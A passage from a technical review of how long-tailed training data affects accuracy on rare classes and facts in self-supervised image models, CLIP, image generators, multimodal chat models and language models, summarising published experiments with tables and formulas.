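The supervised model is a two-layer linear network with the smallest weights that score every training image's true class at least 1 above the others. It needs e₁ to classify the frequent classes. For the rare class it could use e₂, which would take a weight vector of length about 1. Memorising the noise in the ten rare images takes a weight vector of length only about 0.1, because their noise vectors are long and almost at right angles to one another. The network therefore fits those ten images perfectly but learns nothing that helps it classify new images of the rare class.

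The self-supervised model minimises the loss of the small linear model solved earlier in this report, so it keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Half the frequent images have a component of −10 along e₂, so the average squared component in that direction is about 50. The average is about 1 along e₁ and 0.01 along each other direction. Any embedding with three or more dimensions therefore keeps both e₂ and e₁, and a linear probe with enough labelled examples can then identify the rare class.

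The theorem shows that, for large d and with high probability, the overlap of the supervised features with e₂ is at most of order d^(−1/10), while the self-supervised features contain e₂ up to an error of order d^(−1/5). These bounds shrink slowly as d grows and leave out constants, so the theorem guarantees little at realistic values of d.

The result depends on the frequent classes varying along the direction that distinguishes the rare class. If the rare class instead lay along a third direction, e₃, in which the frequent images don't vary, the self-supervised model would fail to learn it too. Ten rare images in a million would add about 0.00001 to a noise level of 0.01. The shared variation must also be strong, because an embedding with few dimensions drops a direction along which frequent images hardly vary, even if rare classes depend on it.

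### Tests of the explanation

To test the idea on photographs, Liu and colleagues built images from two halves. Five frequent classes had 5,000 images each, with the class on the left and the right half taken from a random CIFAR-10 image. Five rare classes had 10 images each, with a blank left half and the class on the right. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on this set, either with labels or with SimCLR, then trained a linear probe on 25,000 balanced images of the rare classes. The probe reached 70.1% accuracy with SimCLR's features and 44.3% with supervised features. A network trained with labels on only the 50 rare images scored 36.5%, about the same as random features.

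Maps of the image regions that drive the features are consistent with these scores. The supervised network responded mostly to the left half, while SimCLR responded to both halves.

The test favors self-supervision, though. If the right halves came evenly from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, about 12,500 of the frequent images also contained half a picture of a "rare" class. Those classes were rare as labels but common in the pixels, unlike rare concepts in a web crawl. The experiment shows that supervised networks ignore content their labels don't describe, but it is weaker evidence on whether frequent subjects contain the features that rare ones need.

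Wei and colleagues found related evidence by placing a handwritten digit above each CIFAR-10 photograph, so that either part identified the class, and making the class sizes unequal. A supervised network relied on the digits, which are simpler. They tested it on the photographs alone against a second network, which had to learn the photographs because its training digits were scrambled. On the three classes that were rarest in the unequal data, the first network trailed by 10.6 points when the classes were balanced and by 37.4 points when the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. On the frequent classes, the gap grew only from 21.2 to 26.5 points. Adding MoCo v2 to the training raised accuracy on the photographs.

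Self-supervised networks still overfit rare images. Liu and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 set with five large and five small classes, and found that the difference between SimSiam's loss on training images and on new ones was 0.035 for the frequent classes and 0.081 for the rare ones. They estimated how crowded the embedding was around each image and regularised more strongly where it was sparse. This reduced the difference for rare classes to 0.066 and raised overall accuracy from 84.3% to 85.6%, close to the 85.8% reached with balanced data.

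### Why CLIP's batches help

CLIP learns from people's words, but its accuracy also depends less on class frequency than that of a classifier trained on labels. Wen and colleagues measured this with the rank correlation between how often an ImageNet class occurs in the training data and how accurately the model classifies it. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-Captions, about 450,000 ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. The supervised models used the same augmentations as CLIP and a similar classifier, so that the training task was the main difference.

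A supervised ImageNet classifier chooses among the same 1,000 classes at every step, while CLIP chooses among the captions in the batch. A batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions covers only about 600 classes, and the set of classes changes from batch to batch.

A supervised classifier has one vector per class, which training pulls towards images of that class and pushes away from images of other classes. In the 1,000-concept example with α = 1, the rarest class has 134 images out of a million, so its vector gets about 7,500 pushes for every pull, compared with about 6.5 for the most frequent class. The classifier learns to give rare classes low scores almost regardless of the image. In a CLIP batch of 1,024, by contrast, every caption is the right answer once and a wrong answer 1,023 times, whether its subject is common or rare.

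Wen and colleagues tested this by giving supervised training the same property. At each step, the classifier chose among a random subset of the classes. Smaller subsets reduced the bias more, down to about the level of a CLIP model trained on captions that only named the class. Accuracy was best with around 100 classes and worse with very small subsets, which fits the previous section's finding that batches with only a few classes damage the features.

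Captions also add information that a class name lacks. Wen and colleagues trained CLIP on a series of texts, from a template containing only the class name to the full title, description and tags. More detailed text raised accuracy and weakened its link to class frequency. This resembles Liu and colleagues' explanation, since a caption that mentions a beach or a red collar rewards features that the class label would let the network ignore. Wen and colleagues found no noticeable effect from varying the network type, batch size, augmentation or test prompts.

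Training on web data did not by itself make CLIP less biased toward frequent classes. CLIP was more biased when trained on LAIONet, a set of LAION images matched to ImageNet classes, than when trained on a version of LAIONet with the less imbalanced class frequencies of ImageNet-Captions. More data and more varied images within each class both reduced the bias.

These mechanisms have limits. In one test, Wen and colleagues cut the rarest classes of ImageNet-Captions to one image or none. CLIP trained from scratch failed on these classes, but it did well with a frozen text encoder from a large pretrained CLIP model, which had been trained on those subjects. To match this version of CLIP, a supervised model needed both the encoder's class vectors and the random subsets of classes. With the class vectors alone, it improved on only a few of the missing classes.

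The large public CLIP models remain more sensitive to frequency on birds, flowers and satellite images. Wen and colleagues suggest that such images are rare on the web and may be too different from the rest for a model to generalise to them. We would expect this from the three-class example when a rare subject shares little with the common ones.

A CLIP model can recognise some rare classes surprisingly well, even when trained on a modest dataset. Wen and colleagues list 29 ImageNet classes with fewer than ten matching captions in YFCC-15M. A CLIP model trained on that dataset averaged 48% accuracy on them, ranging from 0% to 100%. It recognised the kuvasz, a Hungarian dog breed with no matching caption, 48% of the time. The caption search may well have missed some kuvasz pictures, but what the model learned from other dogs surely helped.

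### ImageNet with a power law

The power-law test by Vo and colleagues seems to contradict this. Accuracy fell by 8.5 points at α = 1 and by 25.7 at α = 2, far more than Liu and colleagues found.

Resampling also left the model with fewer distinct images, though Vo and colleagues don't say how many. The table shows the maximum number of distinct images each set could have contained if it was as large as ImageNet and repeated images from the frequent classes.

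| α | Share of the top class | Distinct images, at most | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,281,000 | 82.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | about 975,000 | 79.0% |
| 1 | 13% | about 515,000 | 74.2% |
| 2 | 61% | about 62,000 | 57.0% |

Without repeats, the sets would be even smaller, with about 80,000 images at α = 0.5, 9,700 at α = 1 and 2,100 at α = 2. A model is unlikely to reach 57% after pretraining on 2,100 images, so the sets more likely contain repeats.

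At α = 1, the model probably saw at most 40% of the distinct images. MoCo v2 lost 9.5 points when a much smaller balanced set was halved. The comparison is rough, because an image's marginal value depends on the size of the set and the network still learns something from different crops of a repeated image. But the loss of images could plausibly account for much of the 8.5 points. Training on a balanced subset of 515,000 ImageNet images for the same number of steps would separate the effect of imbalance from that of having fewer images.

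The two tests also cover different kinds of skew. ImageNet-LT has a very thin tail but a modest head. Its largest class is 256 times the size of its smallest, yet it has only 1.1% of the images. That is a smaller share than the top class has at α = 0.5, where the ratio is only 32. At α = 1, a single class makes up more than an eighth of the data. Liu and colleagues therefore show that thin tails do little damage, but they didn't test a dataset that a few subjects dominate.

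Even the worst result of Vo and colleagues suggests that features carry over from frequent to rare classes. At α = 2, about 720 of the 1,000 classes would have fewer than ten images. Perfect accuracy on the other 280 or so would contribute only 28 of the model's 57 points, so it must have classified at least 40% of the images in the 720 rare classes correctly. A smaller dataset would leave even more classes with fewer than ten images.

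The training objective may explain part of the remaining difference. Vo and colleagues used DINOv2, whose loss favours equal-sized groups, while Liu and colleagues used MoCo v2 and SimSiam. Caron and colleagues concluded in 2019 that clustering copes worse with a change of dataset than other self-supervised methods. When Wen and colleagues pretrained DINO on LAIONet instead of ImageNet, it did worse on 11 of 12 transfer tasks. Using a random quarter of the prototypes at each step recovered much of the drop. Permanently cutting the prototypes to a quarter worked notably less well, so the variation between steps mattered. Imbalance may not have caused the whole drop, because LAIONet and ImageNet contain different images.

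### Newer tests

Researchers still find that skewed data hurts self-supervised training. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) compares SimCLR on balanced and long-tailed subsets of CIFAR and presents the result as a problem to solve. *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data* (2026) tests how well features learned with labels from imbalanced data transfer to 11 datasets, and notes that few researchers report such results.

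Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data*, went beyond resampled benchmarks and used five long-tailed, web-scraped and synthetic sources. They found images in sparse parts of the embedding, generated variants of them with an image generator, and continued pretraining with the variants added. Averaged over seven tasks, this beat the other methods they compared, and the gains held for both contrastive learning and self-distillation, the family that includes DINO. So self-supervised models can benefit from better coverage of rare subjects, even if imbalance harms them less than it harms supervised ones. The generated images also enlarge the dataset, so some of the gain may come from quantity instead of balance.

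## How image-text accuracy follows concept frequency

CLIP's accuracy depends on class frequency, though less than that of a classifier trained on labels. Udandarao and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in image-text datasets and measured how well models handle each one. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of frequency, so each equal gain in accuracy took several times as much data as the one before.

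### A fixed gain for every tenfold increase

The image-text part of the study covers 10 CLIP models pretrained on datasets of 3 million to 400 million pairs. Udandarao and colleagues grouped the concepts by frequency and averaged the models' zero-shot accuracy within each group, using 17 classification test sets. They also ran two retrieval tests, in which a model searches for the image that belongs to a caption or the reverse. In both kinds of test, performance roughly followed

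accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(f),

where f is the number of pretraining pairs that show and name the concept, and b is the number of points gained when f grows tenfold. The table gives average accuracy for one type of image encoder, ViT-B/16, after pretraining on four datasets. The last column divides the total rise by three, because the four groups lie three tenfold steps apart.

| Pretraining data | 1–10 pairs | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Gain per tenfold |
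|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% | 9.1 |
| CC-12M | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% | 10.5 |
| YFCC-15M | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% | 7.0 |
| LAION-400M | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% | 6.2 |

For LAION-400M, b is about 6, so each tenfold increase in f adds about 6 points to accuracy. A concept with 100 pairs needs 900 more to gain 6 points, then another 9,000 to gain the next 6. Gaining a single point takes about 47% more pairs, since 10^(1/6) is about 1.47. If the line continued to 100% accuracy, a concept would need about 240 million pairs to get there, more than half of LAION-400M.

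The formula also shows how accuracy falls along a long tail. In a power law with α = 1, the concept of rank k has f₁/k pairs, where f₁ is the count of the top concept. Substituting this gives

accuracy(k) ≈ a + b · log₁₀(f₁) − b · log₁₀(k),

which is a straight line in the logarithm of rank. In the 1,000-concept example with b = 6, the concept of rank 10 is 6 points below the top one, rank 100 is 12 points below and rank 1,000 is 18 points below. Most of the decline happens early, so the last 500 concepts differ by less than 2 points. The average concept is about 15 points below the top one. The average image in the pretraining data is only about 8 points below, because most images show frequent concepts. The same model would therefore score about 7 points lower on a test with equal numbers per concept than on one that follows the web's proportions. For other power laws, the line falls by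 αb points per tenfold rise in rank.

Under this formula, collecting more data of the same kind doesn't close the gap. Ten times as many pairs would raise accuracy on every concept by 6 points and leave the last concept 18 points behind the first. In real models, the gap narrows a little. Parashar and colleagues compared models with the same architecture pretrained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B, which is roughly five times larger. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 61.0% on the tail (the rarest 20% of classes) and from 64.8% to 68.0% on the other classes. The formula predicts a gain of about 4 points for both. The larger gain on the tail suggests that gains shrink for concepts the model already handles well.

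### Controls for similar images and web data

Models may be more accurate on frequent concepts because, for these concepts, the pretraining data is more likely to include images that closely resemble the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues compared two CLIP models. One was pretrained on LAION-200M, which is LAION-400M without its duplicates and near-duplicates, and the other on the 150 million pairs left after removing the 50 million most similar to the test data. The second model was much less accurate, but its accuracy still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency.

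This control ranked images for removal by their similarity to ImageNet's validation set, but the evaluation covered many other test sets. Many close matches to test images of birds or aircraft may therefore have stayed in the data. The result still makes it unlikely that near-copies of ImageNet photographs produce the whole trend.

Since web datasets have similar concept frequencies, Udandarao and colleagues also tested a model trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million generated images with generated captions and a different mix of concepts. Accuracy followed concept frequency there too. But image generators are worse at rare concepts, and the one used here presumably learned from web images. A concept that is rare on the web could therefore have both few and poor images in the synthetic set.

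The trend between concept frequency and accuracy also held for three ways of wording the class names, for counts based only on images or only on captions, and for models trained with SLIP and CyCLIP, two modified versions of CLIP's objective. It is therefore unlikely that one choice of prompt or count created the relation. A third factor could still affect both frequency and accuracy, because nobody changed the frequency of a concept while holding everything else fixed.

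### What the averages hide

Each point on the published curves averages many concepts, so the relation looks tighter than it is across individual concepts. As a hypothetical example, suppose that accuracy rises by 6 points per tenfold increase in frequency, that frequencies have a standard deviation of one tenfold step, and that concepts of equal frequency differ in accuracy with a standard deviation of 25 points. The correlation across individual concepts would be about 0.23, so frequency would explain only 5% of the variation in accuracy. Averages over groups of 100 concepts with similar frequencies would have a correlation of about 0.92. A nearly perfect line is therefore compatible with poor predictions for a single concept, such as guenons.

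The straight-line trend in average accuracy may not hold for any single concept. A model might recognise a test image only once it has seen enough examples of the concept, with the required number differing from image to image. If 6% of the images need between 10 and 100 examples, another 6% need between 100 and 1,000, and so on, average accuracy rises by 6 points per tenfold increase in examples, even though each image goes from failure to success in one step. Udandarao and colleagues have no theory of why the relation is logarithmic, and list finding one as an open problem.

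The most serious alternative explanation is that rare concepts are harder to recognize. Many on the list are bird species or aircraft variants, which are hard to tell apart even with plenty of pictures. Comparing LAION-400M with LAION-2B partly addresses this, since the ImageNet classes and their difficulty stayed the same, and the rare classes gained the most accuracy when their counts grew. But the rest of the dataset grew too, so some of the gain may have come from other concepts.

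In the table above, concepts with at most ten counted pairs in LAION-400M reached 52.1% accuracy, while concepts with 1,000 to 10,000 pairs in CC-3M reached only 39.2%. The groups don't contain the same concepts, and the LAION-400M count surely missed some examples, but the difference is large. A model can evidently learn much of what it needs for a rare concept from pictures of other things. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's results don't amount to "zero-shot" generalisation because the test concepts occur in the pretraining data. That is a fair objection to the term, but a concept's count clearly doesn't determine accuracy on its own.

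Counting errors probably make the line too flat. If a concept with a true count of 5,000 has a measured count of 5, its high accuracy raises the average of the rarest group. The LAION-400M results fit this explanation, since accuracy rises by 5.0 and 4.2 points in the steps at the low end and by 9.4 points at the top. The true gain per tenfold increase in frequency may therefore be more than 6 points.

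Accuracy dips among the most frequent concepts in CC-3M and CC-12M. Udandarao and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous and broad words, which also distort the counts. For a broad word such as "dog", accuracy depends heavily on which pictures the test includes. Accuracy also varies more widely among the most frequent concepts, which fits this explanation. It is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it implies that word counts are a poor measure of training examples for the most common words.

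The counts also cover each concept separately, but *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) links CLIP's accuracy to how often two concepts appear together.

### Let It Wag!

To test rare concepts directly, Udandarao and colleagues built a dataset called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the least frequent concepts on their list. It holds 130,000 images, about 450 per concept. They collected the images from Flickr, DuckDuckGo and Bing, kept only those from after January 2023 to limit overlap with pretraining data, and checked the labels by hand.

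All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on this dataset than on ImageNet. The paper reports a drop of up to 20 points, but its full results show gaps of 11.5 to 36.8 points. The table gives some examples.

| Pretraining data | Image encoder | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool | ViT-B/16 | 150 | 57.8% | 21.0% | 36.8 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-B/32 | 151 | 66.6% | 41.8% | 24.8 |
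| LAION-2B | ViT-L/14 | 428 | 75.3% | 51.0% | 24.2 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-bigG/14 | 2,540 | 80.1% | 63.5% | 16.6 |
| DataComp | ViT-L/14 | 428 | 79.2% | 63.0% | 16.2 |
| DataComp-DFN | ViT-H/14 | 986 | 83.4% | 71.9% | 11.5 |

The accuracy gap between ImageNet and "Let It Wag!" is smaller for larger models. Among the high-capacity models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 additional points on "Let It Wag!". This may be partly because a model at 80% on ImageNet has less room to improve there. The smallest LAION-2B model in the table makes 1.7 times as many errors on "Let It Wag!" as on ImageNet, and the largest makes 1.8 times as many, so the gap between these two datasets does not narrow when measured by the ratio of errors.

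The choice of training data matters as well as model size. With the same encoder, training on DataComp rather than LAION-2B raised accuracy by 12 points on the rare concepts but by only 4 on ImageNet, even though DataComp is smaller.

An accuracy gap between two test sets can't show that rarity causes the errors, since the sets differ in other ways. "Let It Wag!" includes aircraft such as the A300B4 and the A310, and many birds and snakes that look alike, while ImageNet mixes dog breeds with teapots and volcanoes. A fairer comparison would pair each rare species with an equally confusable common one. Researchers still use "Let It Wag!" to test rare concepts. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026), for example, uses it to evaluate a sampling method that favours such concepts.

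### Weak features or unfamiliar names

Parashar and colleagues provide evidence on whether CLIP's zero-shot failures come from its image features or its text encoder's handling of names. They found that CLIP models average 60% to 80% accuracy on ImageNet but score below 10% on more than ten of its classes, including the night snake. Accuracy rose with concept frequency in most of their nine test sets. The exception was a set of textures with overlapping labels, such as "dotted" and "polka-dotted".

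REAL-Prompt changes only the class names in the prompt. It starts from the same ChatGPT synonyms used to count concepts, then uses CLIP's text encoder to discard those that are closer to another class. For example, "big cat" is a synonym for "tiger" but could also suggest a tabby. REAL-Prompt then replaces the original name with the remaining name that appears most often in the pretraining captions, so "cash machine" becomes "ATM".

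The change doesn't affect the image embeddings, so any gain must come from the words. On average, accuracy on the nine test sets rose by 4.4 points for rare classes and 2.1 points for the others, which narrowed the gap between them from 13.2 to 10.9 points. Bad names therefore account for some of the bias, perhaps more than these 2.3 points, because the best synonym for a rare concept may also be rare.

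REAL-Linear relies less on names. It searches the pretraining captions for any of a class's synonyms, retrieves up to 500 matching images per class, and trains a linear classifier on their frozen CLIP features. The full version also trains on the text embeddings of the names and averages the resulting classifier with the REAL-Prompt classifier. The table compares these approaches for a ViT-B/32 model pretrained on LAION-400M.

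| Test set | Original names | Commonest synonyms | Retrieved images only | Images and names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.9% | 63.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |
| Flowers | 68.0% | 76.6% | 78.0% | 78.8% |
| Birds | 63.8% | 64.0% | 73.1% | 74.0% |
| Aircraft | 16.7% | 18.0% | 33.1% | 29.6% |
| Satellite photographs | 51.5% | 57.5% | 15.6% | 51.5% |
| Average of nine sets | 62.7% | 65.8% | 62.1% | 68.5% |

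For aircraft, synonyms helped little, but a classifier trained only on images nearly doubled the accuracy. The features therefore captured differences between aircraft that the text encoder couldn't connect to names such as "A310". Birds showed the same pattern, while for flowers a better name worked nearly as well as training on 500 images. The classifier performed very poorly on satellite photographs because LAION-400M contains hardly any suitable images. For some classes the search found at most one, and the images it found were sharper than those in the test set.

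REAL-Linear also trains much faster than REACT, an earlier method that retrieves pretraining images. Training for ImageNet took two minutes instead of 256 hours, and average accuracy over eight test sets was 67.8% against REACT's 65.5%. But REAL-Linear's balanced training set did not remove the bias. Over the nine test sets, accuracy rose by 6.8 points for frequent classes and only 3.5 for rare ones, so the gap widened to 16.5 points. Retrieval can't balance the training set when the collection has few pictures of a class.

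Linear classifiers trained on labelled data show what the features contain more clearly than zero-shot accuracy does. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) trained one on the features of a larger CLIP model. It reached 98.6% on flowers and 91.5% on cars, compared with 76.0% and 77.5% for zero-shot classification with the same encoder. Most of the zero-shot errors on these sets therefore arise when the model matches images to names. Training on labels could partly make up for weak features, since a classifier can give a faint signal a large weight. The result also doesn't cover concepts that have no labelled dataset.

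### Images generated from text

Udandarao and colleagues also tested 24 text-to-image models with 0.4 to 4.3 billion parameters. Each model generated four images per prompt from eight sets of prompts, and programs scored the images for attractiveness and match to the prompt. The scores rose with the logarithm of concept frequency in LAION-Aesthetics, though less clearly than for CLIP.

Those automatic scores are weak evidence. An attractive picture of the wrong bird gets a high aesthetic score, and the match between image and prompt is scored by a CLIP model, which may itself recognise rare concepts poorly. Existing human ratings of the images gave inconsistent trends. Udandarao and colleagues therefore ran a small study with names of people, whose pictures are easier to check. They drew 360 names from Wikidata, a public database, and had Stable Diffusion generate a headshot for each. Six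 volunteers compared the headshots with reference photographs and judged whether they showed the right person. Accuracy again rose with the logarithm of how often the name occurred in the captions.

They also used generated images of frequent and rare concepts to search a gallery of real photographs. The best match showed the right concept less often when the concept was rare. The gap was 13 points for Stable Diffusion XL, 11 for Stable Diffusion v2 and 8 for Dreamlike Photoreal. The search used DINOv2 features, so part of the gap may come from that model.

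Synonyms also help image generators. When Parashar and colleagues asked for a "thorn apple", a poisonous flowering plant, DALL-E 3 added thorns to a flower and Stable Diffusion XL drew an apple with thorns. Both drew the right plant when the prompt said "datura". These are selected examples without an accuracy figure, but they show that a model can fail on one name for a plant it can draw under another. The choice of name doesn't explain every failure. Stable Diffusion XL failed on all the rare concepts they sampled, and their synonyms worked better with DALL-E 3.

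### Chat models that read images

Chat models that accept images often connect a CLIP encoder to a language model through a small network called the projector. They can therefore pick up a frequency bias both when the encoder learns from image-text pairs from the web and when the combined model learns to generate text about images.

Zhang and colleagues measured the second effect in LLaVA1.5-7B. They counted how often each ImageNet class name occurred in the data used to train the combined model, then asked the model what each test image showed. Accuracy was 82.7% for classes with more than 10,000 occurrences and 3.0% for those with fewer than 10. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy, computed over individual classes rather than group averages, was 0.76.

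Two further results make this evidence more convincing than most evidence from CLIP alone. The accuracy of LLaVA's CLIP encoder did not correlate with the same counts, so the classes that LLaVA rarely saw were not simply harder to recognise. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on ImageNet, its accuracy rose from 22.8% to 85.7% and the correlation disappeared.

LLaVA already contained the information needed to classify ImageNet images before fine-tuning. A linear probe on its last layer reached 77.1% accuracy, while the best method of getting an answer from the model itself reached only 47.6%. Fine-tuning the projector alone closed the gap. Training on captions that mentioned the class names also worked, reaching 92.0% on flowers, compared with 97.6% for training on direct questions and answers.

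The 3.0% figure somewhat overstates the problem. An answer counted as correct only if it contained ImageNet's name for the class, so "ATM" would be marked wrong for a cash machine, as would "dog" for a kuvasz. Names that are rare in training data are often names people rarely use, so the scoring itself penalises rare classes.

Newer models do much better on ImageNet. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) gave models no list of classes and matched each free answer to the nearest class name. Qwen3-VL scored 68.7% with ImageNet's original labels and 76.7% with corrected ones, and LLaVA-OneVision scored 62.0% and 70.6%. Matching answers to class names makes the test more lenient than Zhang and colleagues' test, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The gains of about 8 points from corrected labels also show that some of these models' apparent failures, perhaps including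 some on rare classes, were labeling errors. Average accuracy on ImageNet doesn't show how much of the frequency bias remains.

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) has 3,500 questions that ask a model to name what a picture shows, from famous landmarks to obscure species and crafts. Gemini 3 Pro answered 47.4% correctly, Kimi K2.5 46.3% and GPT-5.2 28.0%. Models did better on sports and brands than on nature, where they often gave a general answer such as "flower" when the question asked for the species. Zhou and colleagues think this is because web data contains more sports and brands. The overall scores are low partly because Zhou and colleagues removed every question that five leading models all answered correctly and thinned out the other easy ones. The scores therefore don't measure how much of the visual world a model knows.

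Looking up facts doesn't remove the gap either. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) reports the accuracy of two systems that answer questions about pictures by searching Wikipedia material, with the questions sorted by their subject's monthly page views.

| Monthly page views | SKIP | RA-CM3 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 74.3% | 71.1% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 65.8% | 63.4% |
| 100–1,000 | 54.2% | 52.7% |
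| Fewer than 100 | 41.2% | 40.3% |

Accuracy again falls by a roughly similar amount for each tenfold drop in page views, about 11 points for SKIP. Page views measure public interest, not the number of training examples, though the two are probably correlated. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* attributes the gap to missing material in the search collection, because both systems show the gap. But in a hand check of 1,200 errors, the subject was missing from the collection in only 26% of cases. The two systems could also share a weakness in recognising obscure subjects.

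### Rare emotions

Emotion words show a similar pattern in video. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, tested chat models on short clips of faces, 45 for each of 11 emotion labels. Because the models' pretraining data is secret, the researchers used the frequency of each emotion word in Google's corpus of scanned books as a stand-in for its frequency in that data. They scored each emotion with F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

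Word frequency correlated with F1 score at 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL. Gemini's F1 score was 0.60 on happiness, 0.26 on disappointment and 0.09 on helplessness. With Chinese word frequencies, the correlations were 0.63 for Gemini and 0.75 for Qwen.

With only 11 emotions, a correlation of 0.79 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.94. How often a word appears in books is also a rough proxy for how often it appears in captions, and many uses of a word such as "neutral" surely have other meanings. Helplessness may be harder to see in a face than happiness. Agarwal and colleagues call the word counts a correlative measure, not a causal one.

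The errors are better evidence of a frequency effect. Models often labelled disappointment as sadness but rarely labelled sadness as disappointment. If the two expressions merely looked alike, we would expect mistakes in both directions. A preference for the more common word explains the asymmetry, but that preference could come from the language model as easily as from weak image features.

Agarwal and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on about 1,500 clips with equal numbers per emotion. Its predictions spread more evenly and it did better on the rare emotions, so the model could learn to tell them apart. The same happened with two video classifiers that don't use language, even though the balanced set was a sixth the size of the unbalanced one. Both classifiers had done badly on rare emotions after training on the unbalanced clips, and one had F1 scores of 0.70 for happiness and 0.18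 for contempt. Skewed labels can therefore produce this pattern without any web captions, so it is unclear how much of the chat models' bias comes from their pretraining.

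## Rare facts in language models trained on web text

Web text also has a long tail, and language models do worse on the rare facts in it. This is easier to study in text than in images, because researchers can search text directly and a few developers publish their full training data. With that data, researchers can count how often a fact appears, delete every mention of it and retrain the model.

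### Counting entities, facts and terms

In text, a concept can be an entity (the poet Dante), a fact that connects two entities (Dante was born in Florence), a term such as the number 23, or a whole language. Terms are the easiest to count, because a program only has to match a string. Entities are harder, since "Florence" can be a city or a person. Facts are the hardest, because pages can state the same birthplace in many ways.

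Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found the entities with an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database. Running it over 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

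A manual review of 300 of the matching documents found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of 30 therefore means about ten documents that give the answer. Counts based on only one of the two entities predicted accuracy less well, and they no longer correlated with it for questions with fewer than five documents that mention both.

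Facts that are common in one text collection also tend to be common in others. Across five collections, including Wikipedia and C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, the rank correlations between document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Kandpal and colleagues therefore doubt that adding more sources would help much with rare facts.

### Question answering and document counts

The largest BLOOM model, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents, much like the log-linear relation in CLIP.

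On Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, human annotators who could read the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Models given the right Wikipedia paragraph showed the same trend, which suggests that rare questions are not inherently harder.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect by retraining. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then deleted every document relevant to 100 trivia questions from each frequency group, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, so those documents had helped the first model answer them.

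The two models hardly differed on the rare questions because the first model already got most of them wrong. Deleting documents therefore can't show that adding documents would have fixed those errors.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured popularity by Wikipedia page views rather than counts. Their question set, PopQA, has 14,000 questions generated from the database Wikidata, covering 16 relationships such as a film's director or a person's occupation. Nearly all the gains from model size were on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%.

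Popularity mattered little for some relationships. Models answered questions about countries well even for obscure subjects, probably because a name is often a clue to the country. A film's title gives little indication of its director, and accuracy on questions about directors rose steadily with popularity.

### Arithmetic and the frequency of numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested whether frequency also affects skills that should depend on applying a rule. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), they counted how often each number appears in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection, and gave arithmetic problems to GPT-J-6B, a model trained on it. They compared the model's accuracy on problems whose first number was in the most frequent tenth with its accuracy on problems whose first number was in the least frequent tenth.

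| Task (two worked examples in the prompt) | Average accuracy | Gap between frequent and rare numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points |

The "rare" numbers still occurred millions of times, so a shortage of examples of the numbers themselves probably doesn't explain the gap. The model may have memorised products that appear often in text. Difficulty could also explain part of the gap, since small and round numbers are both common and easy to multiply. But accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 24 and 23, which are about the same size.

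The frequency gap almost vanished when the task was to convert decades into years, which GPT-J-6B did nearly perfectly with eight examples in the prompt. The conversion only requires adding a zero, and once a model has learned that rule, it works equally well for rare and common numbers.

### What scale has changed since

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated BLOOM's results on questions about rare facts and concluded that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy. Newer models have done better than such forecasts implied, but making models larger is still an expensive way to improve accuracy on rare facts.

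Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored each reference for whether it existed and fitted the topic. Because most training data is secret, they estimated each topic's frequency from the number of works about it in the OpenAlex database. For 16 models with known sizes, the score followed

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀P + 0.46 · log₁₀S − 5.19),

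where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

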